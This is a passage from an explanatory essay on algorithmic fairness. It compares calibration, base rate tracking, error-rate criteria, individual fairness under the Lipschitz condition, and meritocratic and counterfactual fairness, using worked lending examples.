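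Hedden's second version of the case answers this. He takes any calibrated algorithm that predicts default or reoffending, even one whose inputs reflect past injustice, and randomly assigns the people it scores to two rooms. The algorithm might fail every criterion except calibration between the rooms, but it still wouldn't be unfair to anyone because of their room. Such an algorithm could have learned from other people's data, so the source of the data can't make the difference.

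A better objection is that rooms are unlike races, because a person's room has no effect on her coin, whereas race has affected where people live, what they earn and how often the police stop them. Hedden agrees that they differ, but replies that a single counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary. That is true if the criterion is meant to hold for every possible grouping. But there could still be a narrower requirement that applies only to groups with a history of unjust treatment, and an example about rooms can't test that.

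Hedden's rooms are also very unusual. If someone split these 40 people at random into two rooms of 20, the chance of getting exactly rooms A and B would be about one in 138 billion. Random halves of a large population would have nearly the same error rates, so when error rates differ greatly between two races, there is good reason to look for an explanation other than luck.

### Whether a score can mean the same thing for everyone

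The usual argument for calibration is that it makes a score "mean the same thing" whatever a person's group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups. In her example, everyone receives a risk score of 8 out of 10, and the groups are of equal size. The table shows how likely each group is to have the predicted outcome.

| People who score 8 | Men | Women | Men and women |
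|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| All | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

The score is calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together, but not by sex. Emily is a white woman aged 20 with a score of 8. Her chance of the outcome is 80 per cent based on her race, 67.5 per cent based on her sex, and 70 per cent based on her race, sex and age together. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among these classes the reference class problem, and theories of probability have faced it since the nineteenth century. Anyone who uses calibration by race to interpret Emily's score assumes, without argument, that race is the right class for her.

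Calibrating the scores for more groups helps, but only a perfect system can be calibrated for every group. For any imperfect system, we can define a group that contains only the people it got wrong, and the scores will not be calibrated for that group. Hu adds that if we knew the right class for each person, we could look up that person's probability directly and wouldn't need calibration to interpret the score.

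A defender could say that calibration makes scores mean the same thing on average for groups, though not for individuals. Hu thinks this is little comfort to a person whose own score is wrong. She doesn't claim that calibration is worthless, and her table suggests one use for it. A check by sex would show that women who score 8 are less risky than the score implies. These women could object even though nobody can say what Emily's true probability is. People grouped only because the system turned out to be wrong about them have a weaker complaint, since nobody could have identified them in advance.

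Error rates have the same limitation. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that equal rates for groups don't give individuals equal chances. The imaginary lender approves 67.5 per cent of good borrowers in group B, but none of them has a 67.5 per cent chance of a loan, because those who score 60 or 90 always get one and those who score 20 never do.

*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* gives another argument against requiring calibration. When a manager hires people without an algorithm, we don't usually think she is biased just because her judgements are better calibrated for some groups than others, and it is hard to see why a computer should have to meet a higher standard. One possible reply is that few managers have enough data to check their calibration. A lender with thousands of records can find out that its scores are wrong for some group,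 and has less excuse for continuing to use them.

### Tracking base rates

Eva's *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (2024) defends base rate tracking, a criterion he had proposed two years earlier. It requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. The lender passes because its average scores of 60 and 40 match the groups' base rates.

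The criterion requires that the scores neither exaggerate nor understate the difference between the groups. Eva's reason for both requirements is that a system should treat groups differently only as far as they really differ in the relevant respect.

Hedden's example can't rule out base rate tracking, because the average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each of his rooms. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that every calibrated system satisfies base rate tracking, but a system can satisfy it without being calibrated. For example, if the lender added ten points to everyone's score, the scores would be wrong in both groups, but the difference between the groups' average scores would still be 20.

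Eva thinks a system can be fair without being calibrated. Hu discusses an example in which an algorithm scores drivers by credit history alone.

| Drivers | Actual risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

If the four groups are the same size, young and old drivers have the same average risk and the same average score. A score of 5 per cent is too harsh on old drivers compared with young ones, a score of 10 per cent is too lenient on them, and the two errors cancel out. Eva concludes that the algorithm favours neither age group. Hu doubts this because credit history does not predict how young people drive, yet bad credit doubles a young driver's score. Young drivers with good credit gain from the same mistake, but that does not make up for the harm to those with bad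 credit.

The lender could do something worse without changing group B's average score of 40. It could shuffle the scores within the group, so that likely defaulters got loans and reliable borrowers didn't. Eva presents base rate tracking as only one necessary condition of fairness, so he can say that another condition rules this out.

There is a further objection to the demand not to understate differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of airport security, where all passengers put their bags through the scanner although some are much more likely than others to be carrying something forbidden. Most people think this is fair because everyone is treated alike, and that extra searches for high-risk groups might be unfair. Eva could reply that screening everyone the same way doesn't imply that they are equally risky, whereas a risk score is an estimate of risk. In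 his own example, a court predicts that men and women will reoffend at similar rates when women actually reoffend much less, and this does seem unfair to those women.

The same demand makes base rate tracking conflict with equalized odds, in the version that compares average scores. If good borrowers average 70 and defaulters average 30 in both groups, and the groups' base rates differ by 20 percentage points, their overall average scores differ by only 8 points. Stewart and colleagues prove that the conflict disappears only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and that comparing ratios instead of differences doesn't avoid it. Someone persuaded by the airport example could keep the demand that scores not exaggerate differences, which never conflicts with this version of equalized odds.

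### The cost of mistakes

Calibration and base rate tracking both concern whether scores are accurate. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that accuracy matters for what we should believe about a person, while fairness is mostly about how we treat her. Even if we know exactly how likely it is that John punched Bill, we can't say whether a court should find against John, because a criminal court requires much stronger evidence than a civil one. The standards differ because convicting an innocent person is worse than making him pay damages he doesn't owe.

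Even unequal accuracy isn't necessarily unfair. Hellman imagines an exam that measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. We would want to know whether its errors raise or lower the men's marks before deciding whether it is unfair to them.

Hellman therefore looks at how a system balances its two kinds of mistake. Airport security accepts many false alarms to avoid missing one terrorist. Criminal courts do the reverse. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A court that used Blackstone's ratio for white defendants and a less generous one for Black defendants would plainly be discriminating. Hellman proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. For COMPAS, this ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

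But a difference in this ratio doesn't prove that anyone weighed the mistakes differently. The lender's ratio is 4 in group A and 0.4 in group B, although the lender applies the same threshold to equally accurate scores. The ratio depends on the lender's priorities, but also on how many people in each group would repay and how easy they are to identify. Hellman accepts this. She treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, such as biased data, rather than as unfairness in itself. Her preferred remedy is better prediction, which may involve using race. For example, if unstable housing predicts reoffending among white defendants but not Black ones, a system given each defendant's race can ignore housing for Black defendants.

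Babic and Johnson King take a similar view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They hold that fairness requires a decision-maker to care equally about each group, and they treat a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence that she doesn't. That evidence can easily mislead. In the coin example, the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, but the algorithm's users care equally about both rooms.

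Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, thinks we should judge the threshold directly and stop comparing false positive rates. He imagines the organisers of a caving trip who must exclude anyone over six feet tall. They don't know people's heights, so they go by stride length, which predicts height equally well for men and women. Of the people who would have fitted, they wrongly exclude 40 of 80 men and 20 of 100 women by using one cut-off for everyone. The men's false positive rate is higher because more men have long strides, though the rule is no stricter for them. To equalise the rates, the organisers would have to exclude some women while admitting men who were just as likely to be too tall.

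The lender could nearly equalise its false positive rates, at 10 and 13 per cent, by requiring a score of 86 from group A and 50 from group B. It would then refuse 30 people in group A who scored 60 and lend to 15 people in group B with the same score. Long argues that a gap in error rates is not by itself a reason to change the thresholds, but that different thresholds are fair when a mistake harms one group more than the other. For example, an unaffordable bail payment may do more damage to a family that is already poor.

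Long goes too far in saying that equal false positive rates always require different thresholds. The lender's cruder scores, described earlier, are calibrated and give equal error rates with a single threshold. But among people who used to score 60, they favour those in group B over those in group A. Long could still object to this unequal treatment, which now comes from the scores instead of the threshold.

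### When a high score brings help

Long also imagines officials who use COMPAS scores to decide who receives money rather than who goes to jail. They want to help everyone at high risk of rearrest. The scores, the defendants and the error rates do not change.

| Mistake | Black defendants | White defendants | If a high score means jail | If a high score means money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score for someone who would not reoffend | 45% | 23% | Detains a harmless person | Pays someone outside the target group |
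| Low score for someone who would reoffend | 28% | 48% | Releases someone who commits a crime | Denies money to someone it was meant for |

Harmless Black defendants have the stronger complaint when a high score leads to jail, but if it leads to a payment instead, the stronger complaint is from white defendants who were at high risk and got nothing. Equalising false positive rates in the payment case would mean requiring a higher score from Black defendants before they were paid, which is not what ProPublica's readers wanted.

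Long takes this as a reason to drop false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Other philosophers conclude that we can't judge a system's predictions apart from their use. Beigang's *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness* separates unfair predictions, which contain systematic errors about some group, from unfair decisions, which distribute a good unjustly. On this view, the two problems need different solutions. The money example shows that fairness doesn't require equal false positive rates for every use of a score, but the rates may still matter when a score is used to decide whom to jail.

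### Background injustice

Some philosophers doubt that any criterion can be right for all groups, because what a group is owed depends on its history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one and its makers could improve it without unreasonably harming predictions for the advantaged group. In their view, people who use such a model reinforce past injustice if that injustice caused the inaccuracy. This account does not apply to Hedden's rooms, since neither room is disadvantaged.

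Hedden replies by distinguishing an unfair algorithm from an unfair society. He compares the problem to a charge for driving in a city at rush hour, which costs poor drivers a larger share of their income. Rather than exempt them, the city would do better to keep the charge to deal with traffic and cut their income tax to deal with inequality. Similarly, a government could leave an accurate algorithm alone and address the injustice through other policies. This advice is of little use to a lender, which can't change the tax system. Hedden concedes that when no other remedy is available, there may be good reason to modify or abandon an algorithm, though he would not call the algorithm itself unfair. In those cases, he might recommend the same thing as Lazar and Stone for different reasons.

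Grant identifies a problem he calls evidentiary unfairness. Disadvantaged people tend to have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay a loan find it hard to prove it. Living in a poor neighbourhood counts against a reliable borrower as much as an unreliable one. In the lending example, 13 of the 40 good borrowers in group B are in the lowest score band, compared with 6 of the 60 in group A.

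The people in Hedden's room B have the same difficulty. Four of the ten whose coins land heads have labels that point to tails, compared with one of ten in room A, and this isn't unfair to them. So weak evidence must be unfair for some further reason, such as the discrimination that left good borrowers in a poor neighbourhood. Grant's diagnosis does point to a remedy that the error rates alone would not suggest. The lender could look for evidence that reliable poor people can supply, such as a record of paying rent on time.

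### Comparing matched pairs

Beigang has also tried to reconcile predictive parity with equalized odds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would compare only matched pairs of people, one from each group, who differ only in the protected attribute.

We can illustrate this roughly by pairing the lender's applicants from the two groups who have the same score. There are 20 pairs at 90, 15 at 60 and 30 at 20. In each group of 65, 33 people would repay. The lender approves 35 people in each group, of whom 27 would repay and eight would default. Both groups therefore have a true positive rate of 82 per cent, a false positive rate of 25 per cent and a positive predictive value of 77 per cent. The criteria no longer conflict because the matched groups have equal base rates.

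The comparison leaves out 35 people in group B, all with scores of 20, because nobody in group A is left to pair with them. If discrimination is why so many people in group B have low scores, matching removes the people whom discrimination harmed most.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise a deeper objection, that race and sex can't be separated from the traits that go with them. Suppose an algorithm has no data on anyone's sex but learns that people who studied mathematics make good programmers. Schools and families steer boys towards mathematics and girls away from it, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is part of what it is to be a man or a woman in our society. On that view, the algorithm does take account of sex. A woman matched with a man on every such trait would no longer be a typical example of a woman, so we would learn little from the comparison about how the system treats women.

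Weinberger replies that we can study the signals of race and sex instead. We could, for example, change only the name on an application and see whether the decision changes. This works for a manager who reads names but is less helpful for a lender whose model doesn't use them.

The objection seems wrong in its strongest form, which implies that any fairness measure based on a race label in the data is meaningless. Researchers used such labels to discover that an American hospital's scores understated how ill Black patients were. A more modest version is that anyone who uses these measures should explain what they take race or sex to be and why the label captures it. That explanation matters more for Beigang's method than for most, because the method depends on deciding which differences between two people count as differences in race.

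### Whether any statistic can settle the matter

Participants in this debate don't always mean the same thing by fairness. Hu observes that Hedden asks whether a system is unfair to individuals because of their group, Eva asks whether it is unfair to groups, and Long asks whether the procedure is fair. A counterexample that applies to one of these notions of fairness may not apply to the others.

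Green and Hu argued in 2018 that the theorems prove only that certain statistics are incompatible, and that calling this the impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. He thinks we should examine the organisations that use these systems and the politics around them.

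The lending example supports Green and Hu. Suppose that members of group B repay less often because employers have discriminated against them and they earn less. Now suppose that group B is everyone under 25, and that they repay less often because they haven't had time to build up savings. The lender's statistics could be the same in both cases, so it would pass or fail the same criteria. But a good borrower whom the lender refused would have a stronger complaint in the first case, whether she directed it at the lender or, as Hedden might advise, at the employers.

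## Individual fairness as treating similar people similarly

If the lender refuses a reliable borrower in group B, she can't tell from the group's error rates whether the lender wronged her in particular. She would have a more direct complaint if she could point to someone very like her who got a loan. Dwork and colleagues defined individual fairness as a mathematical rule that applies this kind of comparison to every pair of people.

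Online advertising prompted the proposal in "Fairness Through Awareness". In 2010 the Wall Street Journal described how the tracking network x+1 used people's browsing, shopping and location to sort them into 66 groups, such as "White Picket Fences". Capital One used the groups to choose which credit cards to show each visitor. This raised the worry that companies could steer minorities towards worse offers. Under the proposal, the card company would only say which customers it wanted. The network, which holds the data, would enforce the fairness rule.

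### The Lipschitz condition

Individual fairness first requires a similarity metric, a function d(x, y) that gives the distance between two people for a particular task. A distance of 0 means they don't differ in any way that matters, and a distance of 1 means they are about as different as two people can be. Two people might be similar as loan applicants but very different as candidates for a nursing job. Dwork and colleagues want the metric to be public and open to challenge, and expect that usually a regulator would impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it.

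The metric doesn't determine who should get what. Two advertisers could use the same metric even if one wants customers with good credit and the other wants customers with poor credit.

The second ingredient is chance. Instead of answering yes or no, the system gives each person a probability of each outcome, written M(x). Fairness then requires, for every two people x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

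Here D measures how far apart the two people's chances are. Mathematicians call the requirement a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast an output can change as the input changes. When there are only two outcomes, D can be the difference between the two chances of approval, as Dwork and Ilvento note in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018). If two applicants are 0.05 apart and one has an 80 per cent chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 75 and 85 per cent.

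Dwork and colleagues also offer a version of D based on ratios, which allows a relative difference of only about 5 per cent in the chance of each outcome. The first applicant has a 20 per cent chance of refusal, so the second applicant's must be between 19 and 21 per cent, and their chance of approval between 79 and 81 per cent. This version is stricter at short distances, and it allows the metric to exceed 1 for people who are very different.

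Many rules satisfy the condition. The simplest gives everyone the same chance, since the difference between any two people is then zero. To choose among the rules, the decision-maker states a loss for each possible decision about each person, and a computer finds the rule with the lowest average loss that satisfies the condition for every pair of people. Computers can solve this problem efficiently because it is a linear program, meaning that the loss and all the limits are weighted sums of the unknown chances.

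Suppose the lender earns $100 on a loan that a borrower repays and loses $100 on a default. Suppose also that a regulator defines the distance between two applicants as the difference between their scores, divided by 100.

| Score | Applicants, both groups | Average profit per loan | Chance of a loan with a cut-off of 50 | Chance under a rule that meets the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | $80 | 100% | 70% |
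| 60 | 45 | $20 | 100% | 40% |
| 20 | 95 | −$60 | 0% | 0% |

The cut-off earns $5,700 and the other rule $3,720. No rule that meets the condition earns more, because the chance of approval for an applicant who scores 90 can be at most 70 percentage points higher than for one who scores 20, and for an applicant who scores 60 at most 40 points higher. But the $1,980 difference depends heavily on the metric's scale. If the regulator doubled all the distances, up to a maximum of 1, the lender could approve 80 per cent of applicants who scored 60 and everyone who scored 90, and earn $5,520.

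### What happens to cut-offs

The lender's cut-off violates the condition most obviously for people just either side of it. Applicants who score 49 and 51 are 0.02 apart, so their chances of getting a loan may differ by at most two percentage points, but the first is certain to be refused and the second to be approved.

Moving the cut-off wouldn't help. A certain yes and a certain no are 1 apart, so a yes-or-no rule can give two people different decisions only if the metric places them at least 1 apart. When applicants vary continuously, a chain of small steps connects any two of them, and the decision can't change at any step. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* that in such a population, only yes-or-no rules that treat everyone the same satisfy the condition.

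The condition therefore gives lenders a reason to use lotteries. Two applicants who both score 60 would each have a 40 per cent chance of a loan, even if only one of them got it. Fleisher, in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021), mentions a similar complaint about law, that a strict rule of similar treatment would forbid a minimum driving age. Few people think a driving age is unfair, and using a lottery to decide which 16-year-olds may drive would hardly be better. A supporter of the condition could answer that a sharp line is sometimes worth having because it is predictable and easy to apply, but would then be admitting that other considerations can outweigh the condition.

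### Where the metric comes from

Dwork and colleagues say that "one of the most challenging aspects" of their framework is justifying the assumption that a metric for comparing people is available. They observe that many organisations already use similar measures. Lenders have credit scores, and some colleges combine test results with grades. AALIM, a project to support heart doctors, finds patients with similar records so that a doctor can see what other doctors concluded about those patients.

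A similarity measure designed for another purpose may hide the unfairness it is meant to detect. If American hospitals had compared patients by predicted cost, a Black patient would have counted as similar to a healthier white patient, and treating the two alike would have satisfied individual fairness. For this reason, Fleisher doubts that a medical system such as AALIM would supply a suitable metric.

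Another option is to learn the metric from data, for example by finding which traits best predict repayment and counting people as similar if they share those traits. Eva objects that this uses one algorithm to check the fairness of another. If the second algorithm must also satisfy the Lipschitz condition, it needs its own metric, and so on without end. If it doesn't, it is unclear why we should trust it. Usually, several models also predict equally well from different traits, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect, and each could produce a different metric. Dwork and colleagues suggest letting people help choose the metric that applies to them. Eva replies that someone with an optimistic view of race relations might choose a metric that couldn't detect racial bias, and that choosing it wouldn't make the system fair.

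That leaves human judgement, but the lender's 200 applicants form 19,900 pairs, too many for a panel to assess one by one. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, propose that experts judge only a small random sample of pairs. No method can guarantee fairness for every pair from such a sample, so they use a weaker requirement called "metric multifairness". For each set in a large collection of sets of pairs, the average difference in treatment may exceed the average distance by no more than a small tolerance.

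The choice of sets matters because if the lender compared only group A as a whole with group B as a whole, the average distance between them might be large, and the lender could favour unreliable people in A over reliable people in B. Kim and colleagues therefore use many overlapping sets defined by simple rules, such as applicants from either group with steady jobs and no missed payments. Squaring the number of sets only about doubles the number of judgements needed. The method works even if the metric is too complicated to learn.

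However, the guarantee still applies only to averages. If the average gap in approval chances within a set is two points, up to one pair in ten could have a gap of 20 points or more. Each set also has to be reasonably common in the sample, so people with rare combinations of traits have less protection.

Other researchers ask people for judgments that are easier to make than a numerical measure of similarity. In Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum's *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019), judges link people who they think deserve similar treatment. Bechavod's *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) belongs to a line of research in which auditors review a system's decisions and need to report only one violation if they see any. When auditors disagree, a majority can decide. Both approaches still require someone to choose the judges or auditors.

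### Whether similar treatment is enough

Fleisher accepts that similar treatment may often be necessary for fairness, but denies that it defines fairness. He imagines a college whose system rejects every applicant, and a risk tool whose makers add the same large amount to every defendant's score for no reason. Both treat similar people similarly, but he thinks both are unfair.

These complaints are non-comparative, so someone who uses "fairness" only for comparisons could agree that the college acts wrongly and still accept the definition. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, also doubts that the two systems necessarily discriminate, because neither puts a particular group at a disadvantage.

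Räz has counterexamples that are harder to dismiss. The condition limits how far apart two people's chances may be, but it doesn't require the better applicant to have the better chance. If the distance between applicants is again the difference between their scores, all three of these rules satisfy it:

| Score | Rule that follows the score | Rule that reverses the top | Rule that reverses everything |
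|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 30% | 10% |
| 60 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 20 | 20% | 20% | 80% |

Under the last rule, the people most likely to default are eight times as likely to get a loan as the best borrowers. This is a comparative wrong, so the distinction between two kinds of complaint doesn't help. A lender that wanted to make money would never choose such a rule, but the middle rule shows how someone with a grudge could use the loophole. The middle rule does the most harm to whichever group has the most people at the top, cutting the average chance of a loan from 60 to 36 per cent in group A but only from 40 to 28 per cent in group B.

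Räz and Fleisher both favor combining individual fairness with group criteria. Räz also recommends checking the order of people's scores as well as the distances between them, and Fleisher regards the Lipschitz condition as one tool among many.

### Biased judges and prior judgements

Fleisher also objects that the people who supply the metric may share prejudices. Averaging many opinions reduces random mistakes but not shared ones. If 100 judges each misjudge a distance by about 10 points in random directions, their average will be off by about one point. If they all overstate the distance between Black and white applicants by 10 points, so will their average. Much of this prejudice may be unconscious, so even sincere judges could produce a biased metric.

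Fleisher concedes that all moral thinking relies on human judgement, so the objection isn't specific to individual fairness. He proposes checking the results with group statistics, which can reveal a pattern that no judge noticed in any single pair. Critics can also inspect a published metric, though they would learn little from one that a computer had inferred from thousands of answers.

He also argues that we can't use individual fairness to determine what is fair, because we must already know that to choose the metric. He compares two universities. One favours white applicants because racism on campus makes Black students less likely to succeed there. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores because the test may be biased and they have had less access to preparation, so a Black applicant who scored 1250 counts as similar to a white applicant who scored 1400. Each university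 could write a metric under which it treats similar people similarly, so only a prior moral judgement can distinguish the two.

This is a mathematical version of Hart's point about like cases, and Räz shows how empty the condition can be. If the data are so detailed that no two people have the same record, and the metric puts any two different records at distance 1, then every possible rule satisfies the condition.

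The objection shows that the condition is not a complete definition, but the condition can still be useful. Once a regulator has published a metric, an applicant can prove that a lender has broken the rule. Fleisher considers a similar reply, that the metric usefully combines many separate judgements into one standard. Group criteria also depend on prior judgements about which groups to compare and which rate to equalise. Binns argues that individual fairness still fails to treat people truly as individuals, so using a metric does not avoid generalising about them.

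### Values that resist measurement

Fleisher's last objection is that some tasks have no correct metric. In one example, a university is choosing between Bridget and Claire, who have the same grades and both scored 1300 on the SAT, the American admissions test. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and the admissions committee can't decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320. The committee prefers higher scores, but it could reasonably remain undecided, because 20 points don't settle how community service compares with science.

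If Bridget and Claire had been exactly equal, any improvement to one of them would have broken the tie. Philosophers call such values incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them both. Fleisher argues that the metric should put Bridget at almost no distance from either version of Claire, since the committee has no preference between Bridget and either one, but should put the two versions of Claire further apart, since one is clearly better. No metric can do both, because the distance between two points can never exceed the sum of their distances to a third.

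Dwork and colleagues say in a footnote that their definition doesn't strictly need that last property. Dropping it doesn't solve the problem, because chances of admission are numbers and have the property anyway. If Bridget must have the same chance as both the old Claire and the new one, then the old and new Claire must have the same chance, so the extra 20 points don't improve Claire's chance of admission.

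A better reply is to reject Fleisher's assumption that two people must be similar if a committee can't choose between them. Bridget and Claire are not very similar, which is partly why the choice is hard. A metric could, without contradiction, put Bridget 0.3 from both versions of Claire and the two versions 0.02 apart. But the university could then give Claire a chance 30 percentage points higher or lower than Bridget's without breaking the rule. So the objection doesn't show that a metric is impossible, but it suggests that the condition will give little guidance when a committee most needs it.

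Fleisher suggests ranking people by similarity instead of measuring distances. He admits that a ranking would constrain decisions less, and that Bridget and both versions of Claire would have to tie.

### Never favouring the less qualified

In 2016, Joseph and colleagues proposed a different criterion for individual fairness, which researchers call meritocratic fairness. It requires that a less qualified person never be preferred to a more qualified one. Applying it requires only a ranking of people by merit, not a measure of how similar any two people are.

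Ben-David and colleagues describe the idea correctly in words, but their formula also counts it as unfair to give a better and a worse applicant the same decision. By that formula, a lender that approved two people with scores of 60 and 90 would be treating the person with 90 unfairly.

In its ordinary sense, meritocratic fairness forbids the two reversed rules and allows the lender's cut-off, since the cut-off never refuses someone a loan while approving someone with a lower score. Unlike the Lipschitz condition, meritocratic fairness also lets a lender approve everyone who scores 51 and nobody who scores 50.

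The lender passes if merit means a person's estimated chance of repaying, but fails if it means whether she would actually repay, because it refuses 19 people who would have repaid and approves 24 who will default. No lender could meet the second standard without perfect foresight.

Fleisher objects that oppression affects who has merit, so rewarding merit will tend to reproduce the effects of oppression. The accurate bank described earlier would pass the test even though it refuses people whose low incomes result from discrimination. A supporter could define merit more generously, for instance by giving credit for what people achieved with few advantages, but that would require the same kind of prior moral judgement as choosing a metric.

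### Changing the protected attribute

Counterfactual fairness compares a person with herself. It requires that she would have received the same decision if her protected attribute had been different. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, write it as:

P(Ŷ(S ← s) | X, S) = P(Ŷ(S ← s′) | X, S)

S is the protected attribute, X is everything else known about the person, and the arrow means "set to". The formula requires the person's chance of getting a loan to be the same whichever value we set S to. A related measure, the Unfairness Score, is the share of people who would get a different decision if S were changed.

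It is less clear what else would change along with the attribute. Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a loan applicant whose race or gender changes while all her other attributes stay the same. A model that never uses race would pass this test automatically, so the bank that judged people by postcode would pass even though it refused most of group B.

But according to the survey, the definition also depends on a causal model of which traits affect which others. If belonging to group B affects where people can live, then changing a woman's group might change her postcode too. A woman the bank refused because she lived in the south of the city might well have got a loan if she had belonged to group A, since most of that group live in the north. Under this causal model the bank doesn't meet the definition, which seems the right verdict.

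The causal reading requires someone to judge what the applicant's life would have been like if her protected attribute had been different, and no data record that. Two experts could disagree about whether her income, her schooling or only her address would have changed, and so reach opposite conclusions about the same bank. The test also needs data on the protected attribute, which lenders may not have.

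Fleisher raises a different problem with the narrower test, in which only the protected attribute changes. The test forbids any use of that attribute, so a university that adds points to Black applicants' scores would fail, as would one that favours white applicants. Dwork and colleagues called their approach "fairness through awareness" partly because a metric can take differences in the attribute into account.

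### Base rates in place of distances

Eva thinks we can keep the idea behind the Lipschitz condition without a metric for individuals. His own group criterion, base rate tracking, has two parts: scores must not exaggerate the difference between two groups' base rates, and they must not understate it. He points out that the first part has the same structure as the Lipschitz condition. The second part also has a counterpart for individuals, an "inverse" condition that requires a system to treat people differently if they differ.

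Eva argues that groups have an advantage over individuals because we can measure how similar groups are. For a system that predicts who will enjoy the next James Bond film, two groups are similar if they have about the same base rate, meaning the share of each group who will enjoy it. A single person has no base rate, so we can't measure how similar two people are in this way.

This approach doesn't need panels of judges or competing models, but it does need moral judgement. Someone has to decide whether base rates are still the right measure of similarity when discrimination has affected them, and which groups to compare.

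Eva tests both criteria on six abuses that Dwork and colleagues wanted to prevent. Four of them are ways of excluding a group, either openly or through a proxy such as its neighbourhood. He finds the criteria about equally good on these four. Each detects the abuse if the group counts as similar to everyone else under that criterion, and may miss it otherwise.

The other two abuses are better evidence for individual fairness. In one, a lender deliberately approves the least reliable members of a minority so that it can use their defaults to justify refusing the group later. In the other, which Dwork and colleagues call reverse tokenism, the lender rejects a well-qualified member of the majority so that it can point to him when minority applicants complain. A suitable metric would detect both, because the lender treats similar people very differently. Base rate tracking can miss them, because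 the groups' average scores may hardly change.

Eva replies that no such metric is available, and that other group criteria would detect these abuses in realistic cases. That is plausible for the first abuse if the lender does it on a large scale, but less convincing for the second, since one token may be enough. If the lender refused one more good borrower in group A, the group's true positive rate would fall only from 90 to 88 per cent, and nobody would notice the change. The refused man could complain by naming a similar applicant whom the lender approved.

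### Comparing imperfect systems

In Ben-David and colleagues' framework, a fairness criterion is individual if the treatment of a small, fixed number of people is always enough to prove a violation, whatever happens to everyone else. For the Lipschitz condition and meritocratic fairness, two people are enough. Group criteria lack this property. For example, no list of refused applicants from group B can prove that the lender violates demographic parity, because it may have approved enough others to satisfy it.

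They add that a criterion should identify who has been mistreated. Meritocratic fairness does, but a violation of the Lipschitz condition shows only that two people's chances are too far apart, not whether one was too low or the other too high. They also sketch a new criterion that needs neither a metric nor observed outcomes. If a lender approves several people, it must also approve anyone whose features lie between theirs. For example, if it lends to someone with an income of $30,000 and savings of $20,000, and to someone with an income of $50,000 and savings of $10,000, it must also lend to an applicant with an income of $40,000 and savings of $15,000. This makes sense when more of each feature is always better, or always worse.

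Real systems will rarely satisfy any such criterion perfectly, so organisations need a way to choose between imperfect systems. Ben-David and colleagues offer several measures, which can disagree sharply. Suppose 100 applicants are alike and a lender approves only one of them. The rule is 99 per cent unfair when measured by the share of people with a valid complaint, but 1 per cent unfair when measured by the share of decisions that would have to change to make it fair, because refusing the approved applicant would be enough. Ben-David and colleagues point out that this correction would make one person worse off and nobody better off.

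A more cautious method prefers one rule to another only if every set of people that proves the first unfair also proves the second unfair. It often gives no answer. Suppose Ann, Beth and Cara are alike. One rule refuses only Cara, and the other refuses Beth and Cara. Only the first rule treats Beth and Cara differently, and only the second treats Ann and Beth differently, so the method can't rank the rules, even though the first refuses fewer people.

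Counting mistreated individuals can also show whether the mistreatment falls mainly on one group. If the lender mistreats a borrower who would repay whenever it refuses her and approves someone who will default, then it mistreats 6 of the 100 people in group A and 13 of the 100 in group B. Unlike a difference in error rates, we can use this count to identify each mistreated person and compare her with someone who was approved but will default.

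A real borrower couldn't make that complaint, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. She could, however, prove a violation of the Lipschitz condition with only the metric, her own chance of approval and that of one similar applicant, though a lender is unlikely to show her another customer's file.

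## Whether individual and group fairness conflict

Suppose the lender had money for 100 loans and knew which applicants would repay. It would like to lend to the 60 people in group A and the 40 in group B who would repay, but demographic parity requires it to approve 50 people in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 50 | 40 |
| Approved, would default | 0 | 10 |
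| Refused, would repay | 10 | 0 |
| Refused, would default | 40 | 50 |

The ten good borrowers the lender refuses in group A can object that ten people in group B got loans and will default. Changing the number of loans would not solve this. With 40 loans for each group, the lender would refuse 20 good borrowers in A, and with 60 it would lend to 20 people in B who will default. Any number in between would also produce a total of 20 mistakes of these two kinds.

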